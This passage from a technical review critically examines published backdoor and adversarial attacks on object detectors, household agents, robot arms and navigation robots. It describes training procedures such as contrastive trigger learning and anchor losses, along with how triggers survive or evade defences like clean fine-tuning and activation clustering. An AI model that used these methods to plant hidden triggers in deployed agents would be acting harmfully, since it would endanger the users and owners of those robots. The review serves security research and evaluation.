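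The abstract also reports a 36.62% advantage for the mug attack at the default position. That figure matches the gap between the mug and the average of three older attacks. Two of those attacks normally spread a faint pattern over the whole image, and they did poorly when confined to a corner. The mug has no advantage over the fixed patch at the default position.

The success measures are lenient for some goals. Relabeling objects counts as a success if at least one object in the image gets the kind of wrong label the attacker wanted. Inventing objects of any class counts if the detector draws at least one box where there is no object. Detectors without a backdoor also make this mistake, which may explain part of the 58.3% success rate for a fixed patch in places where it was never trained to work. Liu and colleagues give no comparable rate for a clean model, and no false triggering rate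 for the backdoored one. COCO contains many photographs of cups, so the small change in normal accuracy suggests that ordinary cups don't often activate the backdoor. But nobody measured how it responds to other mugs, which matters if the attacker's mug is meant to be the only one that works.

### More positions or more angles?

The gain from 20.5% to 91.4% comes from a comparison in which position, size and viewing side all changed together. Only one preliminary experiment isolates position. In it, Liu and colleagues moved the flat pattern between two places during training instead of keeping it in one. Average success across the image rose from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.4%, depending on the pair of places. When the two places were far apart, the trigger still worked poorly at positions far from both.

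This experiment had no mug and no change of view, yet one extra position raised success by a factor of three to eight. Most of the final gain therefore probably also came from covering more positions. There is no matching experiment for angle. Training one model on a single picture of the mug at every position and size, then testing it on pictures from other sides, would have been enough. Without that comparison, the extra views could account for a large part of the gain or none of it.

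The tests also don't show how the backdoor responds to a new angle. For each position, Liu and colleagues picked one of the mug's views at random, and they don't report holding any views back from training. As described, the test measures whether the detector recognises familiar pictures of the mug in new places and against new backgrounds. A model could pass by learning each picture separately. The backdoor might still fail when the camera sees the mug from a different height or from between the trained angles.

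The mugs in the test pictures were also pasted in. A pasted mug keeps the lighting of its original photograph, casts no shadow on the table and is never partly hidden behind another object. The backdoored detector was never run on images of a real mug in a room, from either a still or a moving camera, so the claim that the backdoor works with deployed cameras at any angle and across varying distances is a prediction from edited images. A mug is also a fairly easy test, easier than a chair or a desk lamp, because it is nearly cylindrical. Apart from the handle and any printing, it looks much the same to every camera at the same height.

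There is a theoretical reason to treat angle separately from position and size. Dunnett and colleagues argue that a backdoor can become nearly independent of the trigger's position and size if the detector's early layers treat a pattern in much the same way when either changes, and if the poisoned examples vary both. Training then fits a single template that matches the trigger across these positions and sizes.

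Turning a mug brings new surface into view and hides some of the old. Shifting or resizing a picture keeps its content, so neither can produce the back of the mug from its front. The model has to learn the different sides from examples or already have features that link them. A pretrained detector may have such features for common objects like mugs, in which case a few views could be enough. Testing on a range of angles left out of training would show whether they are.

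When the goal was to make the detector label objects "person", the attack succeeded in 84.7% of images with the mug in the corner and 82.6% on average across positions. Moving the mug lowered the average success rate by only about two percentage points, so most failures probably depend on the rest of the scene. The attack might therefore fail every time in one scene, even as the mug appears in many parts of the robot's image, and work nearly every time in another.

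### From pasted triggers to photographs

Training on edited pictures is risky for an attacker who wants to use a real object. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, tested physical triggers in videos filmed from moving cars and flying drones. They found that the usual method, pasting triggers into training images, was not effective against detectors in these conditions, although it works on classifiers.

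Dunnett and colleagues used real traffic signs from that work to test a stronger attack. Their method adds a penalty during training whenever the detector confidently gives a triggered object its true label. The detector learns to suppress that label when the trigger is present, so the object either disappears or gets the attacker's label. For training, they pasted a blue square onto the signs as the trigger, in a fixed position for some models and in random positions for others. They then tested both kinds of model on new pasted examples and on photographs of signs carrying a physical trigger. The table gives the share of signs that disappeared.

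| Detector | Pasted, fixed place | Pasted, random place | Photographed, trained on fixed place | Photographed, trained on random places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8% | 83.7% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 89.4% | 62.0% | 63.2% |
| DINO | 97.8% | 92.3% | 85.2% | 76.8% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% | 87.1% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

Every detector did worse on photographs than on images with pasted triggers. Varying the trigger's position in training did not close the gap, since the models trained on random places still lost between 16 and 26 points. On three of the four detectors, these models did slightly better than those trained on a fixed place, even though they were tested on photographs with the trigger in all the available places and the fixed-place models were tested only on the matching place. An attacker who cannot control where the trigger sits on the sign therefore loses little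 on these detectors. The remaining loss must come from other differences between pasted and photographed squares, such as lighting, camera quality and angle, which the study did not separate. If the mug backdoor lost as much, its average success of 91% would fall to between 65% and 75%, but this is only a rough guide because signs and mugs differ so much.

Dunnett and colleagues also found that a high success rate can hide a weak attack. They tested BadDet, the earlier attack they build on, with the trigger in a fixed position during training. Faster R-CNN then gave 94% of photographed signs the attacker's label, but it also detected the true sign in 99% of cases, so a car would have received both labels. The measure that Liu and colleagues use for relabelling also counts such double detections as successes. The problem is probably smaller for DETR, which matches each object to one prediction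 during training. Dunnett and colleagues found far fewer double detections in DINO, a related model that uses the same kind of matching.

Other backdoors have worked in a wider range of real conditions. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) used a shop-bought T-shirt as a trigger that makes the detector miss its wearer. They trained on real photographs of the shirt and tested on 19 videos with about 11,800 frames. In nearly all of the six general scenarios, three detectors missed the wearer more than 98% of the time on average. Distance and lighting mattered most, because they determine how clearly the camera records the shirt. The attack still succeeded 78% of the time on average after a user retrained the backdoored model to recognise new categories.

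In *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025), the trigger was an arrangement of two objects: a person holding an umbrella overhead. A fixed phone camera filmed the person at distances of 1 to 17 m. In one video, the person turned in a full circle, and the two detectors misread or missed the person in 95.7% to 100% of frames. The umbrella looks similar from all sides and stays above the person during the turn, so the arrangement changes little, but it would look different from a drone overhead.

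The drawback of this flexibility is false triggering. When the umbrella was in the wrong place, the false triggering rate averaged between 0.5% and 3.9% of frames, and reached 11% in one video. Most of these errors came when the umbrella was close to a position that counted as a trigger.

### Defences

Liu and colleagues did not test the mug backdoor against any defence. Mirroring or shrinking the image would probably do little to stop it, because the detector learned the mug in many positions and sizes. Li and colleagues trained classifiers in the same way, and the backdoors kept working under both changes.

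Retraining on clean data is another option, but Dunnett and colleagues found that a small amount was not enough. After they fine-tuned their backdoored detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, the detectors still missed at least 40% of triggered signs in most cases. Compressing images before detection did not reliably stop the attacks either. In the setting most favourable to the defender, the relabelling attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time, and stronger compression damaged normal detection.

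Zhao and colleagues tested a method that flags suspicious inputs by pasting pieces of other objects over them and checking whether the detector's output changes as expected. It caught 5 of 30 triggered images when the attack relabelled the person and 1 of 30 when it hid the person. They attribute the low detection rates to the pasted pieces, which disturb the arrangement of person and umbrella and so switch the backdoor off before the method can detect it. A single mug doesn't depend on such an arrangement, so the method might work better against it.

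## A knife or a vase as a trigger for a household agent

A detector only lists the objects it sees, but a household agent also has to act on them. Zhan and colleagues planted backdoors in such agents with BEAT, a method they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They say object triggers are difficult mainly because an object's appearance changes with viewpoint and lighting. Their results are good evidence that training can make an agent respond to a knife or a vase in many different places, but weaker evidence that it can make the agent respond to them from many different angles.

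### The attacker's plan

The attacker fine-tunes an open model, or a commercial one through its maker's fine-tuning service, and then releases it. The agent has to complete ordinary tasks well enough for people to want it.

Zhan and colleagues tested the attack in two simulated benchmarks. In VAB-OmniGibson, the trigger is a kitchen knife, and the attacker wants the agent to pick it up and put it on the sofa. This usually takes at least six steps because each action is small, such as turning, approaching an object or grasping it. In EB-ALFRED, the trigger is a vase, which the attacker wants the agent to pick up and drop on the floor. Tasks in this benchmark take fewer steps because the actions are broader, such as "find an apple".

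Each benchmark had 100 test scenarios without the trigger object and 100 with it, none of which appeared in training. Some gave the agent a new task in a familiar home, and others placed it in an unfamiliar one.

### Learning the plan, then when to start it

In the first of two training stages, the model imitates recorded runs. Some are ordinary tasks completed successfully in homes without the trigger object. For the rest, the researchers put the object in plausible spots around various rooms and let an ordinary agent work on a user's task until the object came into view. A scripted program then took over and carried out the attacker's plan, and the model learned from the program's steps. The trigger appears under many conditions in these runs, as it does in the mug pictures that Liu and colleagues used for their detector.

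Imitation alone produced many false alarms, probably because the recorded attacks differ from the ordinary runs in more than the presence of a knife, though Zhan and colleagues did not test this. In VAB-OmniGibson, the attacks come from six homes and the ordinary runs from 11, and most of the attacks include a text record in which the attacker's plan is already under way. A model can learn to rely partly on the room or the wording, and may then start the plan in a kitchen that has no knife.

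The second stage, contrastive trigger learning, removes these other differences. The researchers took each recorded attack, deleted the object from the simulated home and replayed the same actions up to the point where the agent had first seen it. This gave them two images with the same text history, one with the knife and one without. They then trained the model to prefer the first step of the attacker's plan when the knife was in the image, and the ordinary next step when it wasn't.

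Let *v*₊ be the image with the object and *v*₋ the image without it. Let *s*(*v*) be the amount by which the second stage has shifted the model towards the attacker's action and away from the ordinary one, as a change in log-odds. The core of the loss for one pair is

−log σ(β·*s*(*v*₊)) − log σ(−β·*s*(*v*₋)),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss reacts to a shift. The term with *v*₊ penalises missed triggers, and the term with *v*₋ penalises false alarms. Suppose that training shifts the model by the same amount *s* on both images. The sum is then lowest at *s* = 0, where it equals 2·log 2, or about 1.39. Making the model readier to attack everywhere therefore gains nothing, and neither does making it more reluctant everywhere. The loss can fall further only if the model reacts differently to the two images, and they differ only in the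 object.

The method also mixes in ordinary examples so that the model keeps the skills it learned in the first stage. When Zhan and colleagues skipped the first stage, an agent built on the open model Qwen2-VL-7B recognised when to start almost perfectly, but it achieved the attacker's goal in at most 67.6% of tests and completed only 3% to 4% of ordinary tasks. The model thus needs the first stage to learn how to carry out a task and the second to learn when to switch.

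### Missed triggers and false alarms

An attack counts as successful if the home ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with the knife on the sofa. A false trigger is a run in which the agent writes backdoor reasoning even though the object is absent. The table shows both rates with the first stage alone and with both stages.

| Model and benchmark | Attack success rate | False triggering rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
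|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, VAB-OmniGibson | 47.6% → 77.9% | 7.0% → 0% | 10% → 18% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, EB-ALFRED | 40.2% → 59.2% | 22.5% → 0% | 17% → 34% |
| InternVL3-8B, VAB-OmniGibson | 46.5% → 74.1% | 50.0% → 0% | 11% → 23% |
| InternVL3-8B, EB-ALFRED | 69.0% → 80.8% | 81.3% → 0% | 16% → 26% |
| GPT-4o, VAB-OmniGibson | 32.4% (first stage only) | 10.0% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, EB-ALFRED | 55.8% (first stage only) | 19.5% | 14% |

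GPT-4o went through only the first stage because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not offer preference training with images. After the initial training, the attack success rate was zero on both benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to the model's safety training. The backdoor worked only after additional training.

The EB-ALFRED results for InternVL3-8B, another open model, show how false alarms can inflate an attack success rate. After the first stage, the attack succeeded in 69.0% of the tests with a vase, but the agent also started its backdoor reasoning in 81.3% of the tests without one. An agent that nearly always goes after a vase will often succeed when one is present, so the 69.0% is poor evidence that it recognised vases.

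False alarms also make a backdoor easier to notice, because an agent that breaks off to look for a vase doesn't finish its task. InternVL3-8B completed 24% of the EB-ALFRED tasks when it was fine-tuned only on ordinary runs. The first stage of the attack cut this to 16%, but the second raised it to 26%, so a user comparing completion rates would have had no reason to prefer the agent without the backdoor.

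The ordinary EB-ALFRED runs in the training data averaged 9.5 steps. If errors were independent across steps, a false triggering rate of 81.3% per run of that length would correspond to about 16% per step. To keep false triggering below 1% of runs, the agent could trigger falsely in only about one step in a thousand.

Zero misfires in 100 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, a robot that did 20 tasks a day would misfire more than once every two days. The trigger-free tests used homes without a knife or without a vase, depending on the benchmark. Most kitchens contain a knife, so a knife backdoor would go off in ordinary use without any attacker nearby, and the robot's owner would soon notice. An attacker who wanted the backdoor to stay hidden would have to choose a rarer object, which the model would have to distinguish from similar ones. Zhan and colleagues report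 no separate test with lookalikes.

### Which sightings failed

The attack failed for different reasons in the two benchmarks. In VAB-OmniGibson, the agent often recognised the knife and started the plan, but then got stuck while navigating, turning or grasping. In EB-ALFRED, most failures occurred because the agent never started the plan. Zhan and colleagues attribute this partly to vases being small in the image or partially hidden. The right first step also varied, since an agent already holding something had to put it down before it could pick up the vase.

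F1 scores for timing support this difference. The F1 score combines the share of first sightings at which the agent started the plan with the share of starts that were correct, and 1 is perfect. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 0.923 in VAB-OmniGibson and 0.721 in EB-ALFRED. If every start was correct, it reacted to about 86% of first sightings of the knife but only 56% of first sightings of the vase. Its attack success rate in EB-ALFRED was slightly higher than 56%, at 59.2%, and InternVL3-8B shows the same pattern, so some agents may have missed the vase at first and recognised it from a later view.

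The knife was tested in VAB-OmniGibson, an environment from *VisualAgentBench* (2024) that draws a box with an identifier around every task-related object in view. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes make the trigger easier to detect. One of their example actions, "move(9.refrigerator)", suggests that the identifiers include the object's name. If so, the agent could have read the word "knife" instead of recognising the blade, and the word stays the same when the camera moves around the object. Boxes help even without a backdoor. In *IS-Bench* (2025), which tests whether household agents notice hazards, adding them raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety awareness score from 47.8% to 65.7%. The vase results come from images without boxes, so they better indicate how a trigger would perform with a real camera.

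The boxes also affect what we can conclude from the test in unusual places. Zhan and colleagues put knives in bathrooms, gardens, supermarkets, garages and hallways, and the agent started the plan 92.3% of the time. With 27 tasks, that is about two failures, so the true rate could plausibly be between 75% and 99%. The test shows that the backdoor doesn't depend on a kitchen background, but not whether the agent recognises a knife from an unfamiliar side.

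The attack success rates may also leave out some effects of movement. A rate of 77.9% cannot come from exactly 100 tests, so it must have been calculated from a different total. If that total excluded runs in which the agent never saw the knife, the rates omit one of the simplest ways an object trigger can fail.

### After the object leaves the view

The attack is meant to switch the agent permanently to the attacker's plan when it first sees the trigger object, but nothing built into the model keeps it on that plan. At each step, the model receives only the user's instruction, the current image and a text history, without the earlier images. Carrying out the plan takes an average of nine steps across the two benchmarks, and in VAB-OmniGibson a single turn rotates the robot by 90°, which can remove the knife from view.

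The text history probably keeps the plan going when the trigger is out of view. At each step in VAB-OmniGibson, the agent writes down its observations, reasoning and next action, and this text stays in the conversation. The instructions tell it to note anything important because the image will not be kept. The simulator also reports what the robot is holding. An agent that has written that it sees a knife, and has then picked it up, has a written record of the trigger even while its camera points at the sofa. The training examples come from whole attacks, so the model was also trained to continue the plan from such a record.

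This is an inference, because Zhan and colleagues don't report a test that separates the effect of the text from that of the image. An experimenter could wait until the knife is out of view, delete every mention of it from the history, and see whether the agent returns to the user's task. The effect might be weaker in EB-ALFRED, where the agent gets a summary of its earlier actions instead of the full conversation. However, the agent's instructions there allow it to continue with a previous plan.

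If the inference is right, the attack needs far fewer good views than its length suggests. One would almost be enough, although the agent must still find and grasp the object. The plan also helps the attack by sending the robot towards the knife that triggers it, which looks larger as the robot approaches. But if the agent wrongly records that it has seen a knife, it may act on that record for several steps, even if the next image shows a spoon.

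Defenders can check the agent's written reasoning. In a false alarm that Zhan and colleagues quote, the agent wrote that a knife "satisfies the KNIFE law". A program could easily flag a sentence like that, though an attacker could train the model to use less obvious wording.

### What the tests leave open

None of the tests isolates the effect of the viewing angle. The knife and the vase appeared in many places, and each new place changed the distance, background, lighting and angle together. The researchers show pictures in which a partly visible vase, or one of several different-looking vases, set off the backdoor, but these are selected successes. A proper test would keep the vase in one spot, move the camera around it at a constant distance, including to sides not seen in training, and record the share of angles at which the agent starts the plan.

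With the finished backdoor, the agents also completed only 18% to 34% of ordinary tasks, and few people would install a household robot that fails so often. Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o date from 2024 and InternVL3 from 2025, so all three models are old by late 2026. A more capable model would probably recognise the trigger from more sides and get stuck less often while carrying out the plan. It might also be harder to corrupt, as GPT-4o was at first. Every test ran in a simulator, without motion blur, glare or a real camera's noise.

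### Robot arms and cameras that stay put

Research on robot arms reports attacks that succeed more often and are less affected by how the trigger looks. *BadVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor for vision-language-action models that makes the robot fail at its task whenever the trigger is present. The attacker first trains the part of the model that processes images to produce very different features when the trigger is in the picture, then freezes that part and trains the rest on ordinary data. The rest of the model never learns to handle these features, so the robot moves incorrectly when the trigger appears.

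The study measures attack success as the relative drop in completed tasks when the trigger is present, scaled down if the backdoor also harms performance without the trigger. On OpenVLA, across four sets of simulated tabletop tasks, attack success averaged 98.3% for a block of pixels, 97.8% for a red mug and 96.1% for a red stick. Moving the block between the centre, top left and bottom right of the image hardly changed the success rate, while smaller blocks worked somewhat less well.

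This seems to contradict the detector results, in which a patch trained in one corner almost stopped working elsewhere. But the description of the position test does not make clear whether one backdoor worked in all three places or each place had its own. If each had its own, the result means only that the attacker can choose any position before training, not that the trigger can move afterwards.

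Whether the cameras moved also matters, and *BadVLA* doesn't describe them. OpenVLA models for these tasks commonly take one image from a fixed camera and one from a camera on the robot's wrist, so at least part of the view probably changed as the arm moved. The block of pixels would have stayed the same, because software adds it to the image. The mug is a better test, but a fixed camera sees a stationary mug from the same side throughout the task unless the arm blocks it. With such a camera, the consistency requirement only means recognising almost the same picture repeatedly. *FlowHijack* (2026), another attack on robot arms, uses background objects such as a potted plant, which would also look constant to a fixed camera.

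The attacker's goal makes the requirement even easier to meet. An agent needs a long series of correct actions to put a knife on a sofa, but almost any wrong movement can make an arm miss its target. The recorded paths in *BadVLA* start out normally and drift away as errors build up, so the task could still fail even if some frames don't trigger the backdoor.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the object's orientation more directly in *FlipVLA*. They planted a backdoor by altering a small number of stored bits in a finished model, without retraining it. The trigger was a red mug in simulated scenes, which the model saw through a main camera and a wrist camera. When they turned the mug to four angles, upright and upside down, the robot completed at most 1.4% of its tasks. It completed 1.85% at 15°, an angle held out for testing, and less than 10% when the mug was placed in eight different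 positions.

These results are stronger evidence on angle than anything in the BEAT study, but the conditions were favourable. The new angle lies between two of the other angles tested, 0° and 30°, and a mug looks much the same as it turns. The researchers also chose positions with good visibility, so we can learn little from the results about a mug half hidden behind a box.

Zhao and colleagues tested lookalikes. With a green, blue or yellow mug in the scene, the robot completed between 92% and 99% of its tasks. With an orange mug, it completed 65% to 83%, depending on the angle. They suggest that orange is close enough to red to set off the backdoor by mistake. If so, false triggering also varies with the angle, and a single rate averaged over the harmless objects would hide that variation.

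### Tests on a physical arm

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several attacks in the same way and ran three of them on a real robot arm. In simulation, they confirmed that the mug version of BadVLA stops three different models from completing their tasks about 98% of the time. They also warn that this figure counts every failed task as a success for the attack, including tasks the model would have failed anyway. In another experiment, a backdoored model completed only 19% of a set of tasks with no trigger present, so an attack that did nothing would score 81% on that model by this measure.

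Li and colleagues then built BackdoorVLA, which makes the arm carry out a sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. It uses two triggers together, an object in the scene and the word "magic" in the instruction. Averaged over three models in simulation, the attack succeeded 58.4% of the time with both triggers, 46.2% with the object alone, and 66.7% with the word alone. Adding the object to the word thus made the attack less reliable. Many things could cause this, including how the two triggers interact during training, but the word has a clear advantage because the model receives it in the same form at every step.

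For the physical tests, Li and colleagues ran π0-fast, a newer model than OpenVLA, on a seven-joint Franka arm over 200 trials. The table compares the results with those for the same model in simulation.

| Attack | Trigger or pattern | What counts as success | Simulation | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorVLA | Object and word | Arm carries out the attacker's sequence | 48.2% | 50.0% |
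| TabVLA | Object or visual mark | Arm stays in a static state | 94.0% | 20.0% |
| TMA, an adversarial patch | Printed pattern, no backdoor | Task fails | 24.8% | 42.5% |

BackdoorVLA did about as well on the real arm as in simulation, which shows that a backdoor can make a physical robot follow a planned sequence of actions. Without the triggers, the arm completed 60% of its tasks. The attack tests combined a blue cube with the attacker's trigger word in the instruction, so the 50% success rate doesn't measure how well the model recognised the cube. TabVLA, which makes the arm open its gripper, used only the cube as a trigger, and its success rate fell from 94% to 20%.

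The experiment can't establish that changing views caused that drop. The simulated trigger was a red dot inserted into the image, while the physical one was a solid cube. The tasks, training data and lighting also changed. Li and colleagues did not vary the cube's angle or distance separately, so its appearance from different sides is only one possible cause. The patch's higher score on the real arm is also hard to interpret, because it counts any failed task, and real arms fail often.

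*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) extends object triggers to newer robot models, including π0.5. It uses a cup or a bottle of tomato sauce as the trigger and makes the robot move that object to a place the attacker chose. As with BEAT's knife, the robot has to approach the trigger. These tests also ran in simulation, with two camera views.

### Whether a backdoor survives further training

A user who suspects a downloaded model has a backdoor could train it further on clean data. For BEAT, Zhan and colleagues found that a small number of ordinary training steps cut the attack success rate to 0%, though they note that many users lack the computing power to fine-tune a full model. Defenses that need less computing power did little. Instructing the model not to do anything harmful lowered the success rate only from 77.9% to 64.7%. A method that looks for two separate groups in the model's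 internal activity caught 45% of backdoor actions but also flagged 35% of ordinary ones.

For robot arms, the evidence conflicts on whether a backdoor survives further training. *BadVLA* reports average attack success rates of 91% to 98% after further training on other tasks. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports that the same attack's success rate fell to 31.7% in one simulator and 36.6% on real robots after users fine-tuned the model. The difference may depend on which parts of the model the further training changed. The attack introduced in *Inject Once Survive Later* uses everyday objects, such as a blue mug, as triggers and places the backdoor in parts that fine-tuning barely affects. It still succeeded 79.8% of the time on real robots.

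## Attacks on robots that move through rooms: objects, light and foot contact

A robot crossing a house approaches and then passes each object, so an attack that depends on an object can directly affect the robot for only part of the route. An early error also changes every later view the robot has, which can help the attacker or end the attack.

Suppose a robot is meant to move 4 m straight ahead, but an attack first makes it turn 15° to the right. It ends up about 1 m to the right of the intended end point. An object 2 m beyond that point is now 41° to the left of the camera's direction, which puts it out of the image because the camera in the earlier example records only 29° on each side. The error will probably grow if the robot needed the object as a landmark, but the attack may end if the attacker needed the object to steer the robot.

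Robots can also recover from errors. Li and Jiang (2026), in *AdvNav*, say navigation is hard to attack by trial and error because errors build up and because the robot can correct itself. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, argue that a robot can often correct an early deviation, while a late one usually decides the outcome. The route also affects whether a patch works. Yuan and Zhang found that the success of patches meant to hide objects depended more on the camera's path in driving scenes than in scenes filmed around a single object.

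### Steering a robot after it has passed the object

In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured how far one altered piece of furniture can redirect a robot. Their agent follows written instructions through 3D models of real homes, moving between fixed points and recording what it has seen. With full access to the agent's model, the researchers optimised the surface of a sofa, table or other large object. They then moved the agent along a normal route to the object and let it continue by itself.

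When the attack aimed to make the agent stop at the object, the agent did so in 76.0% of test cases, compared with 1.0% when the object was unaltered. The instructions and routes in these cases were not used in the optimisation. Leading the agent to a destination chosen by the attacker was much harder, and the agent ended within 3 m of that destination in 21.6% of cases, up from 3.7% without the attack. The same altered objects cut the agent's success at following its user's instructions from 82.4% to 53.9%, so in many of the cases where the agent went wrong, it did not go where the attacker wanted.

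The attack steered the agent much more often when the object was optimised for several views. When Yang and colleagues optimised it only for the agent's view on arrival, the agent reached the attacker's destination in 4.1% of cases. Adding the view from the next point on the attacker's route raised this to 12.3%, and adding one more view raised it to 19.1%. Objects that filled more of the image were also more effective, especially if they stayed large in the image along the route. The agent's record of earlier images may carry some of the object's influence after the object has left the view, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the later views.

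On a second set of instructions, with longer routes, the attack raised the rate of immediate stops only from 14.2% to 25.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to follow long routes and so tended not to stop early. When they tried to redirect the agent, it passed through the attacker's destination in 78.7% of cases but ended there in only 20.5%.

### Hiding the object that the robot must find

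Earlier work had taken the agent's changing views into account. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) identified the views that contributed most to an agent's decisions and altered the texture and shape of objects in those views. However, changing a whole object takes a lot of work.

*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly transparent patch that an attacker could print and stick on a household object. In the paper's simulation, a robot has to find an object such as a television in an unfamiliar home. If its detector never recognises the television, the robot searches until it runs out of time.

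The researchers placed virtual cameras in circles around the object, at several distances, and kept the positions from which the detector recognised it confidently. They then optimised the patch to increase the detector's average error across these views, a version of Expectation over Transformation. Afterwards, they adjusted the patch's transparency to make it less conspicuous.

Without a patch, the detector missed the television in 19.0% of test views. A patch optimised for one view raised this to 74.4%, optimising over 20 views raised it to 89.3%, and adjusting the transparency raised it to 98.4%. Most of the effect came from the single-view patch. The cameras were all level with the object's centre, so the test provides little evidence about views from above or below. Chen and colleagues describe the test as covering 100 new views, but the percentages fit a total of 121, which may include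 the 20 used to make the patch. Even if the 20-view patch worked in all of those, it would have worked in about 87% of the others before the transparency adjustment.

The effect on navigation was smaller. The table shows how often the robot found each object. "Altered texture" is Liu and colleagues' earlier method, which Chen and colleagues used for comparison.

| Object | Unaltered | Altered texture | Patch |
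|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Plant | 93.8% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Bed | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Chair | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Sofa | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Toilet | 81.3% | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Average | 94.9% | 84.4% | 72.5% |

The altered texture hid the television in 85.1% of views, yet the robot found it in every run. With the patch, the detector missed the television in 98.4% of views, and the robot still found it in 60% of runs. These results are consistent with an attack having to succeed in every view to keep an object hidden. If the robot got 55 independent looks per run, it would fail to find the patched television in about 40% of runs, which matches the result, but it would almost never fail to find the one with the altered texture. Real looks are correlated, so 55 is only a rough guide, but the robot had time for many, since one unsuccessful search lasted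 499 steps.

The patch also made successful searches longer. In successful searches for the television, the ratio of the shortest possible route to the route taken fell from 0.63 to about 0.25. This may be because the robot kept searching until the detector recognised the object.

A change of rendering program may also have weakened the patch. Chen and colleagues optimised it with one program and tested navigation in another that can't display transparent materials. All the tests were in simulation, and the number of runs seems small. They report 100 runs for each object, but the percentages for the plant, bed, sofa and toilet can't come from 100 runs. The smallest totals that fit are 14 to 17, and with so few, a single run changes the rate by six or seven points.

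### Many images, one internal feature

A backdoor attack doesn't have to succeed in every view if the attacker chooses an action that only has to happen once. *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attack, called IPR Backdoor. It makes an agent that follows written instructions stop when it sees a particular yoga ball, wall painting or door. Stopping ends the run, so the agent doesn't have to recognise the object again.

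The researchers controlled the agent's training and pasted the trigger into training images at random positions. At first they only trained the agent to stop when the trigger was present, and it did so in 75% of tests with the ball. They found that the image encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into features, produced much the same features for images with the ball as for ordinary ones. The later stages therefore had little information for telling the two kinds of image apart.

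The solution was to retrain the encoder so that any image containing the ball produces a feature close to that of the word "Stop". Let *E* be the original image encoder, *E*′ the retrained one and *T* the text encoder. For a clean image *x* and the same image *x*ᵇ with the ball added, the method reduces two losses:

anchor loss = 1 − cos(*E*′(*x*ᵇ), *T*("Stop")),

consistency loss = 1 − cos(*E*′(*x*), *E*(*x*)).

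Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two features, so each loss is zero when the features point in the same direction. The anchor loss pulls features from many images toward one fixed point. If two images of the ball each produce features within 20° of "Stop", those features are at most 40° apart, however different the images look. The rest of the model can then learn one link from features near "Stop" to stopping, instead of a separate link for each appearance of the ball.

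The consistency loss keeps the embeddings of clean images where they were. Without it, the encoder can reduce the anchor loss by moving every image's embedding close to that of "Stop", so the agent can no longer tell whether the ball is there. In the test without this loss, the attack worked 2% of the time, and the agent's success on ordinary routes fell from 56.1% to 40.1%. With both losses, the attack worked every time and success on ordinary routes was 56.0%.

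Later training that rewarded the agent for completing its route lowered the backdoor's success rate to 73%, because stopping at the ball earned no reward. When He and colleagues also rewarded those stops, the rate returned to 100%. The final versions worked every time for all three objects and on two agents.

This is strong evidence that the method can link a trigger to an action, but weaker evidence that it works from new angles. The losses only bring together the images used in training. As with the mug backdoor, an unfamiliar side of the trigger will work only if the model already links it to the familiar ones. He and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a photograph of the trigger, and they didn't set aside any viewing angles for testing. The ball is also an easy shape, like the red balloons in the earlier driving attack. The door and the painting are harder because they are flat.

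Many of the tests repeated the same route with a reworded instruction. There were 52 tests for the ball, 117 for the painting and 104 for the door, but people had written only 12, 27 and 24 of the instructions, and ChatGPT reworded these to produce the rest. The underlying collection has three instructions for each route, so the tests probably cover only four, nine and eight routes. The researchers also moved the agent along the correct route to make sure it met the trigger, so the tests leave out any run in which a robot would have gone another way. When they pasted the ball into 99 other routes through unfamiliar homes, the attack worked 97% of the time.

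The study doesn't report a separate rate for false triggering, but the door result gives indirect evidence about it. Most routes through a house pass doors, yet the agent with the door backdoor completed 65.9% of ordinary routes, the same as an agent without a backdoor. It must have learned to respond only to that particular door or to doors that look very much like it.

### A printed trigger on a real moving robot

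*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a printed floor patch on a small wheeled robot. The robot chooses its movements using camera images and a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby obstacles. The patch changes the image but not the scanner readings, which vary along the route. Even if the patch always looks the same, the attack meets the consistency requirement only if the robot responds the same way for every combination of image and scanner reading.

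The backdoor method DGBA trains the robot on many variants of the patch instead of one fixed pattern. With the patch on its route, the robot made the movement the attacker chose, such as turning left or stopping, in 83.5% of trials with one learning algorithm and 76.3% with another. Three earlier backdoor methods succeeded in 12% to 57% of trials. Without the patch, the robot still reached its goal about 90% of the time.

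All the methods used patches with the same kinds of changes in size, angle, brightness and occlusion during training, so these changes alone don't explain the advantage. Huang and colleagues attribute it mainly to the varying scanner readings, but they didn't test the robot with constant readings. They varied the robot's starting direction but don't report success by distance or viewing angle. The experiment shows that a trigger on the floor can work on a physical robot as it approaches, but not how much of the approach the trigger needs.

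### Attacking through the room's light

An attacker can also change something that affects the whole image. Li, Tang and colleagues did this by changing the brightness of a single light that illuminates an entire simulated home. They tested two navigation models, SPOC and FLaRe, on finding an object, fetching one and visiting every room. They report 576 episodes in total, but the three test sets they list add up to 572.

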